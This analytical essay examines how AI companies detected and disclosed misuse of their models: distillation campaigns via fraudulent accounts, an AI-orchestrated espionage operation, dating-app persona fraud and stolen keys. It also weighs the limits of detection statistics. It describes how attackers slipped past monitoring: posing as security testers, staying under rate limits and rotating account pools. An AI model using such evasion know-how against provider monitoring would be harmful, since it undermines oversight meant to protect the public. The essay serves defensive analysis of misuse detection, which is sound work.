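Researchers can test a detector only on attacks they already have, but companies that run AI services face people inventing new ones. Since 2025, some of these companies have published accounts of attackers they found and banned. The accounts are valuable because the attackers and the traffic are real. But each company chooses which cases to describe, and it rarely explains what first alerted it or how much the attackers had done by then.

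### Sixteen million exchanges

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The total averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, over a period Anthropic didn't specify.

Anthropic's example of such a prompt is an instruction for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". An honest analyst could easily write the same prompt. This one was suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The hallmarks Anthropic lists are heavy volume in a few areas, very repetitive prompts and content that is useful for training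 a model. A monitor can detect the first two only by looking at many requests together, as the window test does.

In the DeepSeek case, Anthropic also found synchronised traffic, identical patterns of use and shared payment methods across accounts. An operator can check all of these without reading a prompt, but a company with forty developers might also pay for their accounts with one card and run its programs at the same hour. The DeepSeek campaign was the smallest of the three, with about 1 per cent of the exchanges. Anthropic says Moonshot's accounts were more varied, which made them harder to recognise as one operation.

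Anthropic doesn't say in its disclosure which signal came first. Some of the evidence probably helped only to establish who was responsible. For example, metadata in the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, but investigators are unlikely to have made that comparison unless they were already suspicious. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic cites this as support for its attributions but doesn't say whether a tip ever started an investigation.

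Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic either let the campaign continue while watching it or reconstructed the switch from its logs afterwards. The 13 million exchanges may therefore include some that took place after Anthropic detected the campaign.

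The switch alone would have been weak evidence of extraction. Many honest customers also try a new model on its first day, and a baseline that treats an unfamiliar model as an anomaly would flag many of them.

### Alibaba and the September report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns, which the company attributes to seven Chinese AI developers, and gives totals for five of them. The last column of the table shows each total divided by the number of days.

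| Company accused | Period counted (2026) | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1,640,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The periods differ so much in length that the totals are a poor guide to relative size. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. The short periods may have been unusually busy, in which case their daily averages would overstate the usual rate.

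The Alibaba campaign should have been fairly easy to recognise because, according to Anthropic, the operators added the same instruction to each request. Similar repetition made the template attack detectable in the window experiments. Volume per account would have been less useful. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged around 850 requests a day, or less than one a minute, far below Anthropic's standard rate limits.

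Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. In the letter, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Even if all of those took place in May and early June, about 122 million of the 151 million are missing from this first count. Either most of the campaign happened after Anthropic knew about it, or Anthropic missed a large number of exchanges in its first count.

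The first explanation is probably at least partly right, because Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Anthropic also prefers to identify the organisation behind a group of suspicious accounts before it acts, instead of banning them one at a time. That may well be more effective, but it means that a campaign can continue for weeks after Anthropic detects it.

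The February total for DeepSeek was about 150,000 exchanges, while the September report lists 12.1 million in two weeks. DeepSeek may have collected far more in July, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting this collection.

Request monitoring could do little to detect one of the seven cases. Anthropic says that SenseTime paid data vendors for transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Those people were using Claude for their own purposes, so their requests would have contained no sign of extraction.

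Of the companies accused in the September report, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request sent outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published Chen and Zhang's (2026) *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in June.

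China's government has responded more fully. The day before Anthropic's September report, the Commerce Ministry called similar accusations by US agencies groundless, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique which American companies use too. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate. Its main complaint is about fraudulent accounts and unauthorised copying, which the ministry's argument doesn't address. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* and added a note about an earlier statement, pointing out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

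### Two cases where content revealed little

The September report also covers fraud and hacking. In one case, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played many of the supposed members. Over two weeks in April, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people.

The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Anthropic says no single exchange showed the deception or the money-making, so a content classifier would have had little to detect. But most of the accounts belonged to networks that resell access to Claude, and Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts. Links between accounts may therefore have been more useful for detection than the conversations, although Anthropic doesn't say how this case was discovered.

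In the other case, criminals suspected of ties to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole AI keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A baseline for each identity should handle stolen keys better than any other threat, but for most of those three weeks either no alarm went off or nobody blocked the key.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

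The best-known case helped prompt the shared-memory monitor. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of break-ins. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

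The full report has one clause on how Anthropic noticed the attack: "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". A shorter announcement adds that the company first detected "suspicious activity" and only later established that it was espionage.

An anomaly detector would produce that sequence, but so would several other methods. "Sustained" could describe activity that a content classifier flagged repeatedly, that exceeded a volume limit, or that an analyst kept seeing from the same customer. Anthropic doesn't say whether software or a person noticed the activity first, what it compared the activity with, how many accounts the attackers used, or how long the attackers had been active.

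It is also unclear whether the successful break-ins came before the alarm. Anthropic says the attackers stayed hidden long enough to launch the campaign by posing as security professionals testing their clients' defences, so the alarm came after the attacks had begun. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them.

At its peak the group made thousands of requests, often several a second, and sent Claude far more data than it got back in text. Anthropic uses these facts to show how much of the work the AI did and doesn't connect them with the alarm. They may be less useful for a baseline than they look, because both patterns are also common in honest use. A coding agent, for example, may make several requests a second and read a large program to find one mistake.

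Anthropic's announcement originally gave the speed as thousands of requests per second, and the company corrected this the next day to several per second. Unlike the original figure, the corrected rate would not be an obvious anomaly for a single customer on most services.

The attackers' aim was old and most of their tools were standard open-source programs, but letting an AI run most of the operation was new. The case is evidence that an operator can catch attackers who pursue a known aim by a new method, but it is much weaker evidence for anomaly detection in particular. Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers and began building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks early.

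### What 832 banned accounts have in common

A single case can't show which signals are typical of attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators both helped find them. The study includes only accounts with enough detail to describe using MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and records 13,873 actions.

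They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential harm. The most common activity was developing tools such as malware, found in 574 accounts (69 per cent). Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Their scores averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts, and lateral movement was the best marker of high risk of any technique.

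The number of techniques an account used was much less informative. Its correlation with the risk score was only 0.27, so it accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. The espionage group used 30 techniques and scored the maximum of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues argue that the group stood out because its software let the AI carry out one stage after another without waiting for a person. Anthropic is now developing signals for this sort of behaviour, including long chains of autonomous steps and decisions by the AI to change direction during an attack.

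These indicators separate more dangerous attackers from less dangerous ones, but they may not separate attackers from honest customers, because the study includes only banned accounts. Lateral movement appears in 6.5 per cent of the banned accounts. If 0.1 per cent of harmless accounts also ask about it, the likelihood ratio is 65. If 3 per cent do, which is plausible among professional security testers, the ratio is about 2. A rule that looked only for lateral movement would also miss 778 of the 832 banned accounts.

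The scoring may also explain part of the link with risk. The score includes potential damage, and someone who asks for help operating inside a network they have broken into is closer to doing damage.

The study found that the share of banned accounts with at least medium risk rose from about 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous things, but accept that better detection may have contributed. Better detection could in principle explain the whole rise. Suppose each half-year had 200 low-risk attackers and 200 riskier ones, and Anthropic always caught half of the low-risk group. If it caught 50 of the riskier attackers in the first half-year and 127 in the second, the riskier group's share of banned accounts would rise from 33 to 56 per cent without any change in the attackers.

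### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI published a comparable distillation case, an attempt to obtain its models' protected reasoning. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the activity started at a low level on 1 July and jumped on 24 and 25 July, when, by OpenAI's count, 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the same extraction pattern. By 28 July, when the company says it stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

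An average of four prompts per user is far too few to stand out by volume. OpenAI presumably noticed these users because their prompts were alike, so this is a good example of what an operator can find by comparing accounts.

The date of the first alarm is uncertain. Johnson writes that OpenAI spotted the activity on 1 July. OpenAI dates the "earliest observed activity" to the first week of July, but it could have found that activity later by searching old logs after the spike. The company took four weeks to stop the campaign if the alarm went off on 1 July, or four days if it went off on 24 July.

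OpenAI isn't sure that everyone it saw was part of the same operation. It attributes a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot, but doesn't say how many of the users that includes or how often the attempts succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Independent security researchers were also testing related weaknesses in early July and reported them to OpenAI. If any of their tests are in the same logs, they would look a lot like the campaign, even though the researchers wanted the weaknesses fixed.

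OpenAI's other threat reports are mostly about the people behind banned accounts and what they were trying to do. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia and accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian content network. *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that tried to influence the American debate on technology policy. One group produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills.

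Google and Microsoft have published evidence from other sources. Google's figures on LLMjacking come largely from investigating the victims of theft, and according to Anthropic, Google has also published a tracker of distillation attacks. In July 2026 Microsoft described a way of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic later reported that a suspected Russian spy had used the same method, with Claude's help throughout the operation. The attack is more likely to be real because two companies with different records described the same method, but this doesn't show which company noticed it first or whether one alerted the other.

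### The missing denominator

These reports establish that operators can detect serious misuse, including some that is spread over thousands of accounts. They can't establish how often operators do so, because the calculation needs a number that nobody has:

detection rate = campaigns caught ÷ (campaigns caught + campaigns missed)

A company's report describing ten campaigns it caught would be the same whether it had missed two others (a detection rate of 83 per cent) or 90 (a rate of 10 per cent).

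Catching a campaign of 151 million exchanges is weak evidence of good detection, because a large campaign gives a monitor more chances to notice it. Small campaigns are probably easier to miss, and we can learn little about them from the published cases. Anthropic says its September cases are "the most notable and novel" it has found and aren't typical misuse.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, and their solution might work here. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. An operator could compare two methods of detection that work separately:

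estimated total = (found by method A × found by method B) ÷ found by both

Suppose classifiers find 40 campaigns, investigators find 30, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 100. The two methods together found 58 different campaigns, so the operator missed about 42.

The estimate assumes that the methods are independent, but they probably aren't, because both find conspicuous campaigns more easily. If there were 200 campaigns and half were too quiet for either method to find, the calculation would still give a total of 100, and the operator would believe it had caught 58 per cent when it had caught 29 per cent. The result is therefore better read as a minimum for the number of campaigns missed, and none of these companies has published even a minimum.

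The numerator is also flawed because a campaign counts as caught whether an anomaly detector flagged it, a classifier did, an investigator followed a hunch or another company sent a list of suspicious addresses. Music Business Worldwide, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation. This is sensible, but if half of a company's cases began with a tip, its own monitoring found only the other half. Readers could separate the two if companies recorded how each case began and published the totals.

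False alarms are just as hard to count. Anthropic didn't report in either of its distillation disclosures how many legitimate customers its systems flagged or banned by mistake. When the company detects possible resale or use from an unsupported country, it may ask for proof of identity, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. An honest customer who doesn't want to hand over a passport would lose access too. If Anthropic counted every failed check as a confirmed attacker, it would overstate its precision.

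Even a long investigation sometimes doesn't settle whether an alarm was right. The September report describes a request for help with a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus at a military institute. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said the company didn't know whether the research was meant to produce a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

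### Secrecy and its critics

OpenAI told Johnson that it was withholding further information about its July case "for security reasons". Anthropic publishes some technical details, such as the web domains used by the dating apps, and sends others privately to AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. There is a fairly strong case for keeping details of the detectors secret, since an attacker who knew exactly what triggers an alarm could try to avoid it.

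Critics reply that outsiders must take serious accusations on trust. Johnson notes that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for blaming people linked to Moonshot. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling American models. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Moonshot denied that it made Kimi K3 by distillation. That dispute concerns how one model was made, so it doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's counts of requests.

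Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic's accusations were an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the companies it accuses. It used the February disclosure to argue for restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, and in its June letter it asked Congress to penalise Chinese developers that distil American models. Tian isn't neutral either, because his former employer is one of the accused.

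Some support comes from OpenAI. According to Just Security, the company told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect answers from American models. OpenAI is also a competitor, but it has its own records, and it is less likely that both companies are mistaken than that one is.

A company could keep its thresholds and signals secret and still publish how many accounts it flagged last year, how many it later cleared, how many cases began with an outside tip, and the typical delay between a campaign's first request and the first alarm. These figures would give an attacker little help. An independent auditor could check them against the company's records without publishing any customer's conversations.
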